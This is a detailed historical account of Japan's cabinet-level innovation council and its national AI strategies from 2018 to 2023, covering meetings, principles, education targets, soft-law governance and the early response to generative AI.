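# Japan's Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council and the national AI strategies, 2018 to 2026

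## What the council is and why it was set up in 2018

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議), or Promotion Council for short, is a council of Japan's cabinet ministers that coordinates science and innovation policy across the ministries. The Chief Cabinet Secretary, who coordinates the ministries for the Prime Minister and speaks for the government, chairs it, and all the other ministers of state are members. It first met in July 2018. It is known in AI policy for adopting the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and then AI Strategy 2019, both in 2019. Besides AI, its priority fields from the start included biotechnology, energy, agriculture and public safety.

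### How Japan made innovation policy before 2018

Japan already had bodies for this kind of work. The most senior is the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), which dates from January 2001 and is based on the law establishing the Cabinet Office (内閣府), which handles policy that spans ministries. The Prime Minister chairs CSTI. According to the Cabinet Office's *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（ＳＩＰ） 概要*, an overview of a national research programme, the other members are six ministers, the president of the Science Council of Japan and seven outside experts whom the Prime Minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. CSTI advises on basic science policy and on how to allocate money and people, and it evaluates the largest national research projects.

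The government's fifth five-year Science and Technology Basic Plan, which began in fiscal 2016, introduced Society 5.0, the government's name for a society that joins digital and physical systems to solve social problems. The plan also listed AI among the basic technologies that the state should strengthen. From 2013 to 2017 the Cabinet also adopted a shorter-term strategy each year. Alongside CSTI, separate headquarters oversaw information technology, intellectual property, health and medicine, space, and the oceans, each with its own secretariat. In 2018 one minister, Masaji Matsuyama, was responsible for four of these six bodies, but the government still thought they needed coordinating.

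The idea of joining them up dated back to at least June 2010, when a growth strategy promised a headquarters for science, technology and innovation. The Cabinet Office's *科学技術イノベーション政策推進のための有識者研究会について* (2011) announced a study group on how to build it. One of the group's ten members was Yuichiro Anzai, who appears at nearly every later stage of this history. He was an AI researcher and headed the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a research funding agency.

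### AI policy from 2016

On 12 April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced an Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council. It was to set research goals and draw up an industrial roadmap within the fiscal year, while avoiding *tatewari* (縦割り), in which ministries work separately from one another. Three ministries each had an AI research centre at one of their institutes, according to the communications ministry's *人工知能技術戦略会議の取組状況*: the communications ministry at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the education ministry at RIKEN, and the industry ministry at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Anzai chaired the council, heads of universities and research institutes sat on it with business leaders, and the three ministries jointly ran its secretariat.

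The Strategic Council for AI Technology (人工知能技術戦略会議, 2017) issued its AI Technology Strategy on 31 March 2017. The strategy gave priority to productivity, health and care, and mobility. Its roadmap, which the Cabinet Office published with the council's membership list (*人工知能技術戦略会議 名簿*), had three phases. AI would spread within individual sectors until about 2020. Companies and the public would then use AI and data across sectors until some time between 2025 and 2030, after which the sectors would merge into one "ecosystem". The strategy's immediate measures were research, training, shared data and tools, help for start-ups, and work to improve public understanding of AI. The health, agriculture and land ministries and the Cabinet Office joined the council later because its three original ministries did research but did not run hospitals, farms or roads.

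Several organizations developed separate guidance on how to build and use AI. The communications ministry had drafted guidelines for AI developers in 2017 and was discussing others for users. The industry ministry had a guide to contracts over AI and data, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence was working on ethics for researchers, and the business federation Keidanren was writing principles for companies. All of this was soft law, meaning guidance that carries no penalty of its own. In May 2018, a new expert group began work on overarching principles.

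### Seven months of founding

In December 2017 Abe instructed CSTI to produce an "integrated" innovation strategy by the following summer. *統合イノベーション戦略の策定のプロセス*, a set of Cabinet Office planning slides, lists the problems in each field. For AI, the first is poor cooperation among the ministries concerned, and the second is vague targets.

Abe, as chair of CSTI, then created a coordination council (イノベーション戦略調整会議) on 30 January 2018 to align the ministries while the strategy was being developed. The Cabinet Office's *「イノベーション戦略調整会議」の開催について* (2018) placed it under CSTI, with Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshihide Suga as chair and the science minister as his deputy.

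Its first meeting, on 2 February, lasted from 8:00 to 8:15 a.m. Matsuyama asked the ministers who wished to speak to take about thirty seconds each, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第１回イノベーション戦略調整会議 議事録* (2018). On 19 March they got two minutes each, but ten of the fourteen ministers on the attendance list had sent a deputy, and Suga was away in parliament. At that meeting Hiroto Izumi, a special adviser to the Prime Minister, said further coordination would start from a large sheet on which he had listed everything he wanted each ministry to examine, according to the Cabinet Office's *第２回イノベーション戦略調整会議 議事録* (2018). On AI, he reported that the government did not clearly know which specialists Japan lacked or how many, and that the ministries' training schemes were poorly connected.

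CSTI considered the strategy on 14 June in a meeting that lasted 25 minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *第３９回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議議事録（案）* (2018). The Cabinet adopted it the next day as the first Integrated Innovation Strategy, the yearly plan that replaced the earlier series. Cabinet decisions bind the ministries, and this one included a promise to set up a Promotion Council around the summer. The communications ministry (総務省) included that promise in its summary.

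On 26 June 2018, Izumi explained why the new council was needed at a public meeting of the AI council set up in 2016 and chaired by Anzai. According to the Cabinet Office's *第７回 人工知能技術戦略会議 議事録* (2018), officials presented an action plan that matched each part of the AI strategy with projects the ministries already had. They conceded that nobody had properly checked whether those projects would meet the targets. Training schemes reached hundreds or thousands of people, against an estimated shortage of 50,000 advanced IT specialists and 300,000 ordinary ones. Kenichiro Yamanishi of Keidanren thought the plan looked like a bundle of separate ministry efforts, and Anzai said more than once that it felt wrong to him.

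Izumi went further, saying that CSTI was weak, both in its standing within the government and in its secretariat. He cited the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development, which the Abe government had created to pool several ministries' medical research money. Charts of its nine main projects showed links between the ministries, but he did not believe those links worked. If a dedicated agency could not get ministries to cooperate, he doubted that an ad hoc panel like the one he was addressing could. He proposed a body under the Chief Cabinet Secretary that would work across all six headquarters. He also told Anzai that he did not think Anzai himself believed Japan could win with this plan.

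Izumi was hardly neutral, since he was about to run the new structure. But Keidanren made the same complaint about *tatewari*, it also appears in the planning slides, and the officials' own account of the action plan supports it.

### Members and layers

Prime Minister Abe signed the founding decision, the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略推進会議の設置について* (2018), on 25 July. It is a single page of five articles. The Chief Cabinet Secretary chairs the council, and the science minister stands in for him. The ministers for IT, health strategy, intellectual property, space and the oceans are vice-chairs, and all remaining ministers are members. The Prime Minister is not a member. The council's task is to advance the Integrated Innovation Strategy and to coordinate the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the headquarters for the vice-chairs' five fields and a smaller council on geospatial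 data. CSTI had been the parent of the earlier coordination council. Although the Prime Minister chairs CSTI, it was now one of the bodies that the Promotion Council was supposed to coordinate.

The first meeting took place two days later, from 9:25 to 9:37 a.m. According to the Cabinet Office's *第１回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事録* (2018), Izumi presented two papers, the ministers approved the council's lower-level bodies without objection, three ministers spoke, and Suga closed with a short address.

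Most of the work was to happen in those lower layers:

- **Expert councils**, one for each subject that needed specialist study. AI was the example Izumi gave. Under the Cabinet Office's *「イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議」の設置について* (2018), the Chief Cabinet Secretary picks the subjects, the members and the head of each. They meet behind closed doors unless the head decides otherwise. The head publishes minutes or some other account, and may hold back all or part of it.
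- **A team of senior officials** under a special adviser to the Prime Minister, which meant Izumi. The draft that the ministers approved, the Cabinet Office's *「イノベーション政策強化推進チーム」の設置について（案）* (2018), lists more than thirty posts, from the secretariats of all the headquarters to the finance ministry's budget bureau, the police and the defence ministry's procurement agency.
- **Task forces** within that team, for AI and other single themes.
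- **A secretariat**, the Innovation Promotion Office. On the organisation chart in the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略推進会議について* (2018), Izumi heads this as well.

So one adviser from the Prime Minister's office led both the officials who negotiated for their ministries and the staff who prepared the ministers' papers. He is probably a better starting point than the ministers for anyone asking who shaped the Promotion Council's decisions in these years.

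### What the council can and cannot do

CSTI was established by statute. The Promotion Council rests only on the Cabinet decision of 15 June 2018 and the Prime Minister's document of 25 July, which a later Prime Minister can rewrite without asking parliament. The document has since been rewritten. The version now in force, the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略推進会議の設置について* (2021), was last changed in September 2025, when the new AI Strategic Headquarters was added to the list of bodies to coordinate.

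The council's influence comes from its membership. The ministers who approve its papers also sit in the Cabinet, and its chairman's daily job is to settle disputes between ministries. Every ministry has a chance to block a paper before the council passes it. However, the founding articles give the council no budget and no way to compel a ministry that refuses. Nor does it have the final say on the Integrated Innovation Strategy, which still goes each year to CSTI and then to the Cabinet.

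At the council's first meeting, Izumi wanted government research spending to grow towards 1 per cent of GDP. Finance Minister Taro Aso replied that Japan already spent about as much as other leading countries and got less for it. Each paper in the most-cited tenth cost 6 million dollars of research money in Japan, he said, against 3.4 million in Germany. He also complained that the state was putting 1.9 billion yen into car-engine research and private firms only 400 million, when firms should pay the larger share of work so close to market. Suga asked the ministers to do their utmost in their budget requests. That left the amounts to the ordinary budget process, where the finance ministry has the advantage.

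The council's first meeting took twelve minutes, and the second and third, in September and December 2018, took eighteen each, according to the minutes, including the Cabinet Office's *第３回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2018). That is too short to negotiate a national strategy. Reporters were admitted to the first two meetings only for Suga's closing words. The minutes are good evidence of who presented a paper, what the ministers approved and what each ministry wanted on the record, but they don't show how the paper took shape, which ministry gave way, or over what. Officials did that work between meetings, starting from lists like Izumi's sheet in March. Suga's message that same day had asked the ministries to bring the results of their coordination to the next session. When the ministers raised no objection, the most likely reason is that their officials had already dealt with the objections.

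### The AI meeting of September 2018

The Promotion Council devoted its second meeting, on 28 September 2018, entirely to AI. By then the government had turned the 2016 AI council into the AI Strategy Implementation Council (AI戦略実行会議), an expert group under the Promotion Council, again with Anzai as chair. He attended the meeting with two colleagues and brought the outline of a new strategy.

The Cabinet Office's *第２回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事録* (2018) records Anzai telling the ministers that the United States and China were well ahead in AI, followed by Britain, Germany and France. He said Japan was short of people, timid about investment and divided by ministry, and was falling behind Europe and Singapore too. He gave no figures for these claims. He asked for a single command post to oversee education, research and the use of AI in society, supported by better data and cybersecurity. He argued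 that AI cuts across every ministry's territory, so no existing ministry could be the right place for the command post.

The other two had more specific complaints. Atsushi Shinjo, a professor at Keio University, said that it often took a long time before anyone could use research results. He wanted the government to decide first what kind of systems it was aiming at, then steer research towards them and change the regulations while the research was under way. He also wanted the Promotion Council to take charge of a single standards strategy for the whole government, like the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology provides in the United States. Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, said that when the experts questioned people for the draft, they were rather surprised to find that nobody had designed Japan's AI policy from an overall picture. He also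 warned that a strategy that funded only ideas already known to work would miss the next idea like deep learning, which Geoffrey Hinton and others had developed when it was nobody's priority field.

The ministers mostly described their own ministries' current or planned work. Education Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi promised courses in mathematics and data science for 100,000 university students in the following year, as a first step towards teaching all of them. Communications Minister Seiko Noda spoke of 5G networks by 2020. The industry ministry's representative mentioned its data-contract guidelines and its support for AI start-ups, and suggested preparing a message on AI for the G20 meetings that Japan would host in 2019. Each measure was reasonable, but together they looked much like the separate efforts that Yamanishi had objected to in June.

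Suga closed by assigning the drafting to Izumi's team of officials and Anzai's experts. Together they were to act as the command post for AI, review what every ministry was doing and write a concrete "policy package". The ministries were to start urgent work immediately. The package later developed into AI Strategy 2019.

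## The principles and AI strategies of 2019 to 2022

### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

While Anzai and two colleagues worked on the AI strategy, a larger group was writing the principles that would go with it. This group, led by Osamu Sudo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, had begun work in May 2018. It met eight times that year, according to Maruyama's *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*. On 15 February 2019, the AI Strategy Implementation Council re-established it as one of its own sub-groups and told it to turn those discussions into a proposal for the Promotion Council, according to the Cabinet Office's founding document.

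Sudo's group had 25 members in April 2019. Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, also led Keidanren's task force on AI principles and helped Anzai with the strategy. Members included people from Yahoo Japan, NTT Data, Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, universities, the three national AI research centres and the Japan Medical Association, and one member ran a society on technology for older people. Cabinet Office slides from March 2019 give the purpose as easing public anxiety about AI and promoting its use.

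The Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI declined to define AI strictly. It applied its principles to "highly complex information systems in general" because AI usually runs as part of a larger system. The council started from three values. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool, without depending on it too much or letting others use it to control them. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers social disparities as well as the environment.

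Seven principles follow from these values. The Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (2019) summarises them all:

1. Human-centric: AI must not infringe human rights, people decide how to use it, and those who develop, supply and use it share responsibility for the results.
2. Education and literacy: everyone should have an equal chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, and policymakers and managers must know enough to use AI ethically.
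3. Privacy: no one, including the government, should use personal data in AI in ways that harm people's freedom, dignity or equality.
4. Security: AI cannot always withstand deliberate attacks, so society must assess the risks and fund research to reduce them.
5. Fair competition: a country that dominates AI must not exploit its position to take data unfairly or violate other countries' sovereignty, and wealth and influence must not pile up unduly in a few hands.
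6. Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI must not lead to unjust discrimination, and people should get a suitable explanation of when an organisation is using AI, where its data came from and how it checks the results.
7. Innovation: Japan should work across borders and sectors, develop reliable methods for building and testing AI, and reform regulations that stand in the way.

The group wrote these principles mainly for legislators and officials. Developers and companies were to have a second layer of principles and guidelines. Both layers were soft law. The seventh principle is unusual among them because it is about the government removing obstacles to AI rather than limiting it.

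The Promotion Council considered the text on 29 March 2019, in a 27-minute meeting that also covered smart cities, start-ups and a new research programme. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, no one objected when Science Minister Takuya Hirai asked whether he could take the principles as approved. Near the end, Toshimitsu Motegi, the minister for economic revitalisation, questioned the title. He suggested replacing *ningen chūshin* (人間中心), "human-centred", with *hito ga shutai* (人が主体), which presents people as the ones who act, but said he would not press the point if the ministers had already decided. Hirai replied that the drafters had been thinking of the English word "human-centric" and that the question was how to translate it into Japanese.

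The title stayed the same. Motegi's concern was reasonable, because people can be at the centre of a system that someone else runs for them. The first principle partly addresses it by requiring people to judge for themselves how to use AI.

### The G20 AI Principles

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019, and Hirai had told the ministers in March that he wanted to use the principles there. On 8 and 9 June, the G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba and included AI Principles in their joint statement. Leaders attached these principles to their declaration at the Osaka summit later that month, according to the Government of Japan's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022).

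It is hard to say how much of this was Japan's doing. A Cabinet Office review from 2020 describes the G20 text only as consistent with the Social Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted its own recommendation on AI in May. Japan contributed to that too, and Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, dates its involvement in the OECD's work to 2016, when the communications ministry drafted its first principles for AI research. Japanese officials had therefore been pressing for international principles well before Sudo's group first met.

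### AI Strategy 2019

Anzai, Kitano and Atsushi Shinjo had also brought their proposal for the strategy to the March meeting. Anzai told the ministers that it was more than a collection of ministry projects, which he thought was all the previous year's plan had been and why it had failed. Over the next ten weeks, officials turned the proposal into a government document.

The Promotion Council adopted AI Strategy 2019 on 11 June 2019, at a meeting that ran from 8:21 to 8:37 a.m. The only formal agenda item was the draft of that year's Integrated Innovation Strategy, and the council adopted the AI strategy and a biotechnology strategy along with it. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, speakers from nine ministries described their current or planned work, and none questioned the AI strategy. That strategy remained a decision of the Promotion Council, but the Cabinet backed AI ten days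 later by adopting the Integrated Innovation Strategy, which treated AI, biotechnology and quantum technology as basic to all the rest.

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019) has four objectives:

- to have, for its population, the workforce best suited to the AI era, and to attract talent from abroad
- to lead the world in applying AI to "real-world" industries such as medicine, farming, logistics and manufacturing
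- to develop technology for a sustainable and diverse society
- to lead international networks for AI research and education

The second objective was to compete in industries where value depends on machines, materials and people, and where nobody had yet collected most of the data. The strategy left e-commerce and social networks, where American and Chinese firms were far ahead, for future study.

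AI Strategy 2019 acknowledged that Japan had begun to lag noticeably in research, and that basic and applied researchers had had little contact with each other. It called for reforming the three national AI centres and linking them to universities in a network. RIKEN would concentrate on theory, the communications ministry's institute on language, translation and models of the brain, and the industry ministry's institute on getting AI into companies. A common theme was "Trusted Quality AI", meaning AI reliable enough for a factory or hospital. Funding bodies would also run programmes in English, because of doubts that Japan could staff them alone.

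The deployment measures covered five fields: health and care, agriculture, infrastructure and disaster prevention, transport and logistics, and smart cities. Officials were to design a common architecture for each field so that different organisations' systems could exchange data. The March proposal used the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a model, as Shinjo had urged the previous September. The proposal's goals ranged from bringing robots and sensors onto farms to eliminating transport accidents caused by human error.

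#### Catching up with American productivity

According to the strategy, Japan would need nominal labour productivity growth of over 6 per cent a year to match the United States, Germany and France within about ten years. Labour productivity here means output per hour worked, which in 2017 was $47.5 in Japan and $72.0 in the United States, adjusted for price differences between the countries.

The drafters gave no growth rate for the United States, but the figures imply one. Ten years of 6 per cent growth would take Japan to:

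47.5 × 1.06¹⁰ ≈ $85.1 an hour

For the United States to be at the same level by then, its yearly growth rate *g* must satisfy:

72.0 × (1 + *g*)¹⁰ = 85.1, so *g* ≈ 1.7 per cent

Japan would have needed growth of about 4.2 per cent a year if American productivity had stood still, and about 7.4 per cent if it had grown by 3 per cent a year. The "over 6 per cent" figure therefore assumes fairly slow growth in the United States. Even so, the document concludes that Japan would need a very bold change in its industrial structure. It does not estimate how much of the growth AI could supply.

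#### Education targets

AI Strategy 2019 set its most precise targets for education. It called mathematics, data science and AI the modern equivalent of "reading, writing, abacus", and set the following targets for the number of people learning them each year by 2025.

| Group | People a year | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|
| High-school graduates with basic literacy | about 1 million | all graduates |
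| University and technical-college students at introductory level | about 500,000 | all graduates, whatever their subject |
| Students able to apply AI in their own field | about 250,000 | about 160,000 in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, plus 30 per cent of those in the humanities and social sciences |
| Experts | about 2,000 | about 6,000 companies with capital of 1 billion yen or more |
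| Top-class experts, within the 2,000 | about 100 | about 500 industries |
| Working adults | about 1 million | a quarter of 60 million workers over ten years, minus new graduates |

Most of these numbers come from counting students, workers or companies and taking a share. They are easy to understand but give little information about how many people employers would hire or what a learner should be able to do afterwards. The figure for experts is especially loose because the strategy does not explain why 6,000 companies need 2,000 experts a year.

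To reach the student targets, the government planned to certify good university and college courses, starting with introductory ones in fiscal 2020 and applied ones in 2021. Courses had to count towards a degree. The state would favour universities that taught the subject when allocating subsidies, and companies would ask about certified courses on job application forms.

### The reviews of 2020 and 2021

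In a draft progress review dated 22 June 2020, a year after the strategy, the Cabinet Office reported that 77 of the 89 measures due by the end of the fiscal year in March were on schedule. Research had the lowest share, with 11 of 16 on schedule. The research network had opened in December 2019 and had 109 member organisations. Among infrastructure managers under the land ministry, 35 per cent were using new technology such as AI for inspections, against a target of 20 per cent.

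During the Covid-19 pandemic, people had struggled to claim emergency payments because government systems could not share data properly. The review added measures for remote teaching, contactless services and data links between agencies. The government also brought forward its plan to give every schoolchild in compulsory education a computer.

In June 2021 the score was 154 out of 171, or 90 per cent. Alongside it, the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ戦略2019」の進捗状況及び「ＡＩ戦略2021」への見直し、並びに新ＡＩ戦略の策定について* (2021) says that people could not yet fully feel the effects. Both can be true because officials counted whether ministries had done what they promised. For example, a ministry that published a curriculum on time would have completed its measure even if no university used it.

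That weakness matters most for education. By mid-2021 the government had begun certifying introductory university courses and had subsidised educational software in 4,303 schools, and 732 people had taken part in AI Quest, an online programme that teaches through solving business problems with AI. These figures can't be compared directly with the yearly targets of 500,000 and 250,000 students, and certifying a course doesn't show how many students take it. In 2020 the reviewers had judged that many of the measures meant for all students or all citizens were too small, and two years later the government still had the same targets and 2025 deadline.

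Outside evaluation has been slow to appear. *AI Strategy of Japan* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of national policies, was updated in December 2025 and lists an evaluation of the strategy as planned but not yet done.

The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted the second version, *ＡＩ戦略 2021* (2021), on 11 June 2021. Its subtitle describes it as a follow-up to the 2019 strategy, and most of it continued existing work. It added an objective, numbered zero, to protect lives and property in pandemics and large disasters, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略2021の大目標と具体目標の一覧* (2022). Other additions included work on AI that can explain its results, preparations for guidelines on the government's own use of AI, and simultaneous translation for the 2025 Expo in Osaka.

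At the same meeting, the ministers ordered a replacement by the end of the year. Science Minister Shinji Inoue pointed to rapid digitalisation and the technological rivalry between the United States and China, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Katsunobu Kato, who had succeeded Suga as Chief Cabinet Secretary, spoke of rapid developments abroad in security and ethics.

### AI Strategy 2022: crises and deployment

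Kitano led the drafting this time. His group, the 新ＡＩ戦略検討会議 (2021), held its first meeting online on 26 October 2021. The group had four other members, including Kazuto Ataka of Keio University and Yahoo Japan, who had also served in Sudo's group. Ministry officials attended. An early Cabinet Office draft, *ＡＩ戦略 2022（素案）*, went to this group, and a later one went to the AI Strategy Implementation Council. The Promotion Council adopted the strategy on 22 April 2022, nearly four months late.

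AI Strategy 2022 opens with crises, building on the objective added in 2021. It warns of a major earthquake under Tokyo or along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, and of further pandemics. Covid-19 had revealed what the strategy calls an "unbelievable delay" in digitisation, with officials still passing information on paper and unsure who owned which data. It says Japan must solve these problems before AI can help at all. Its main proposal is a "digital twin" of the country, a constantly updated computer model that could simulate floods, damaged roads and the movement of people to help rescuers decide where to go. It also calls for Japan to lead in using AI against global environmental problems, and to make AI systems more secure and easier to explain.

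Deployment came next because the earlier work had produced courses and research projects but little use of AI. Kitano's group partly blamed attitudes. In its view, too many Japanese companies thought of AI as a replacement for workers. Seen that way, AI is ruled out wherever a mistake is unacceptable, as in surgery, although it could still assist the surgeon. Companies also wrongly believed that only engineers could understand AI and that a firm without huge amounts of data could not compete. The group answered that a company could buy existing AI, offer a service with it, and collect data from customers to improve the service. Government departments were to buy ready-made AI products, partly to set an example.

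This diagnosis is plausible, though the strategy gives few figures to support it. A shortage of skilled staff or old computer systems would also keep companies from using AI, and the strategy mentions shortages of people and slow digitisation elsewhere.

The revised strategy kept the four objectives of 2019 and the education targets, but replaced the 6 per cent growth figure with a general call for drastic reform. A footnote gives 2019 productivity as $47.6 an hour in Japan and $71.6 in the United States. These figures use a different price basis from those for 2017, so only the ratio is worth comparing. Japan's productivity was about 66 per cent of the American level in both years. The main text also drops the measures for education and research, with their dates and responsible ministries, that had filled many pages in 2019. Without them the strategy is easier to read, but outsiders have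 less to check.

Ichikawa blames the frequent revisions on how the government is staffed. Only the communications and industry ministries had much expertise in AI, and even theirs was limited. The Cabinet Office, which had to write strategy for all the ministries, borrowed most of its staff from those two for short periods. This fits Izumi's complaint in 2018 that CSTI's secretariat was weak, and it helps explain why the same few outside experts kept returning.

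### The industry ministry's case for soft law

In June 2020 the Cabinet Office's reviewers asked officials to study how Japan should govern AI, whether by regulation, standards, guidelines or audits. The industry ministry took the lead, and its July 2021 report, *AI Governance in Japan*, favoured soft law over a binding law for all uses of AI. Guidelines for putting the Social Principles into practice followed in January 2022.

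The argument rests on speed. AI changes faster than parliament can amend a law, so detailed rules may soon prohibit harmless uses while missing new dangers. Fixed rules also discourage companies from experimenting. The alternative was to agree on the aims and let each company work out how to reach them, an approach the ministry called agile governance. Its guidelines describe a repeating cycle, in which a company should:

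1. study the benefits and harms its AI could bring, how far the public accepts such uses, and how experienced the company itself is with AI
2. set its own goals for governing AI, in light of the Social Principles
3. compare its current practice with those goals, close the gaps, train its staff and prepare for accidents
4. run the system and keep enough records to explain it to customers and others
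5. have people who did not design or run the system check whether it works, and listen to outsiders
6. return to the first step when technology, law or public opinion changes

The Cabinet Office's slides of April 2019 had warned that an AI system for screening job applicants may reject women if it learns from a history of hiring mostly men. Under the cycle, a company would look for that risk before using such a system, decide what counts as fair treatment, test the results against that standard, and check again as the pool of applicants changes. The company would not need official approval before using the system, and it would face no penalty for skipping the test unless it broke some other law.

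The ministry meant the soft approach for AI in general and did not oppose all binding rules. Medicine, finance and self-driving cars already had regulators, and Ichikawa notes that the government adapted their rules where AI could endanger people.

Ichikawa also offers a cultural explanation. He argues that Western countries fear future AI will threaten humanity, while Japan's religions and popular culture present machines as companions, so the Japanese public has little desire for strict rules. That may be part of the explanation, but Communications Minister Masatoshi Ishida told the Promotion Council in 2019 that people feared AI would destroy jobs and widen inequality. Japan's long habit of promoting industry through cooperation between ministries and companies seems at least as good an explanation, and Ichikawa relies on it to explain why firms follow unenforced guidelines.

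He found that 2.5 per cent of sentences in Japan's 2022 strategy dealt with governance, against 24 per cent in Britain's. His figure of 65 per cent for the European Union is less comparable because it comes from a white paper that preceded regulation. Japan dealt with governance mostly in the industry ministry's guidelines, outside the national strategy. The Social Principles outlasted both the strategy and those guidelines, and the communications ministry's English text of the later AI Guidelines for Business still cites them.

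Voluntary guidelines work best with large companies that have staff to read them and reputations to protect. They often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, as Ichikawa points out, and people who intend to misuse AI will ignore them.

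## Generative AI and the new AI Strategy Council, 2023 to early 2025

### From ChatGPT to a new council

In November 2022, seven months after the Promotion Council adopted AI Strategy 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request. Kitano's group had written the strategy partly to persuade hesitant companies to use AI. By the spring of 2023, people were already using ChatGPT for work and homework, and the government needed a policy on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or sound.

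Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April 2023 and said afterwards that the company was considering an office in Japan. The same day he spoke to the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which was finishing its first white paper on AI. The team wanted a new national strategy, stronger domestic development, more use of AI by government and business, and a review of regulation. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), a summary of the paper, quotes Kazuto Ataka, Kitano and Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, on how much was about to change. Ataka and Kitano had both advised the government on AI Strategy 2022.

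Officials started work before they had a council to advise them. Hideki Murai, a special adviser to Kishida, led a new AI Strategy Team that first met on 24 April. The 25-minute meeting covered precautions for using ChatGPT, the ministries' own plans to use it, and preparations for the G7 summit, according to the AI Strategy Team's minutes (2023). On 9 May Kishida announced a council of experts after talking to six people in their thirties and forties, including heads of AI businesses, as Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). The council met two days later.

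This was the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), chaired by Matsuo. Its name is easily confused with that of Anzai's AI Strategy Implementation Council. A Cabinet Office chart of the "new" arrangements includes both, with Anzai still in charge of the older group.

The AI Strategy Council was formally under the Promotion Council. Its full title, which appears in a Cabinet Office draft from July 2024, identifies it as one of the "expert councils for strengthening innovation policy" that the ministers had provided for in 2018. Under their decision, the Chief Cabinet Secretary, then Hirokazu Matsuno, was therefore responsible for choosing its members and chair. In practice, the council was Kishida's initiative. He announced it, hosted the first meeting at his office and gave the instructions there, although he would attend only once, according to the council's membership list, *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*.

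Besides Matsuo and Kitano, the members were:

- Arisa Ema and Yoshihiro Kawahara, both of the University of Tokyo
- Jun Okada, a lawyer
- Yohei Sadoshima, head of the company Cork
- Kunihiro Tanaka, head of the cloud computing company Sakura Internet
- Shinichi Yamaguchi, of the International University of Japan

Murai's team had fourteen other officials, according to the Cabinet Office's list, drawn from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, four ministries and the offices for cybersecurity, intellectual property and privacy. Unlike Izumi's team of 2018, it had nobody from the finance ministry's budget bureau. Kishida described the officials as working "under" the experts. But the team predated the council, and Murai presented the list of issues that the experts discussed at their first meeting.

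The AI Strategy Council's minutes (2023) of that forty-minute meeting don't name the speakers, but they record disagreement over regulation. One member thought it unproductive to argue about whether to have binding law, and said a sensible law against serious dangers, such as human rights abuses or interference in democracy, could help companies by making the rules predictable. Another preferred soft law wherever possible. The minutes also record an argument for building a Japanese model at least as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. On this view, officials who could only study foreign models from the outside might write safety rules that held back the technology.

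### The Tentative Summary of AI Issues

Fifteen days later the council published its *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), or Tentative Summary of AI Issues, which its members wrote after intensive discussions with Murai's team. They kept AI Strategy 2022 and the Social Principles in place and addressed what generative AI had changed. They also admitted that the field was too new for experts or officials to know more than anyone else.

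The council listed seven risks.

| Risk | An example from the council | What the council wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of secrets and misuse of personal data | A provider works out users' tastes from their chats and targets advertising at them | Developers and providers disclose how they handle data |
| Easier crime | Cloned voices in telephone fraud | Police and courts apply existing law; researchers find ways to block harmful answers |
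| Disinformation | Fake images and fake accounts that sway public opinion | Existing law, and software that detects AI-made content |
| Cyberattacks | Emails that security tools fail to catch | The government collects cases and issues warnings |
| Misuse in schools | Pupils hand in homework written by AI | The education ministry issues guidelines before the summer |
| Copyright infringement | So many imitations that owners can't pursue them all | The government explains current law, then studies the unclear cases |
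| Unemployment | AI takes over drafting and illustration as well as routine checks | The government studies the effects and supports retraining |

The general approach was to apply existing law first and consider new rules only where it fell short. The council asked developers to be open about their training data and how their systems produce answers. It suggested that ministries press the largest developers directly, update the existing guidelines, and look at outside certification and audits. The members noted that it might be hard to check whether a developer was keeping its promises on personal data. This is a serious problem for any policy that relies on disclosure, and it came up again when the government considered a law.

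The members also saw risks in not using AI. Japan already paid foreign firms about 4 trillion yen a year more for digital services than it earned from them, and a supplier could cut off its access. The members wanted government departments to lead by trying generative AI themselves, and people of all ages to learn how to use it well.

The council thought the state should support AI development by concentrating on computing power and data, and leave the models to private companies, which could move faster. It said the supply of computing power fell far short of demand and asked for sufficient public support, while warning that electricity would be the next bottleneck. It also wanted national research institutes to assemble Japanese-language data, and developers who took public money to accept greater responsibility for transparency. The advice was consistent with the shortage, though Tanaka's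 company sold computing power.

The council made a weaker case for Japan's prospects. It considered Japan's technical level roughly equal to that of other countries apart from the United States and China, but gave no figures to show that Japan had caught up since 2018, when Anzai told ministers it was falling behind Europe and Singapore. The council also counted the popularity of Doraemon and Astro Boy, two robots from Japanese comics, among the country's "intangible assets".

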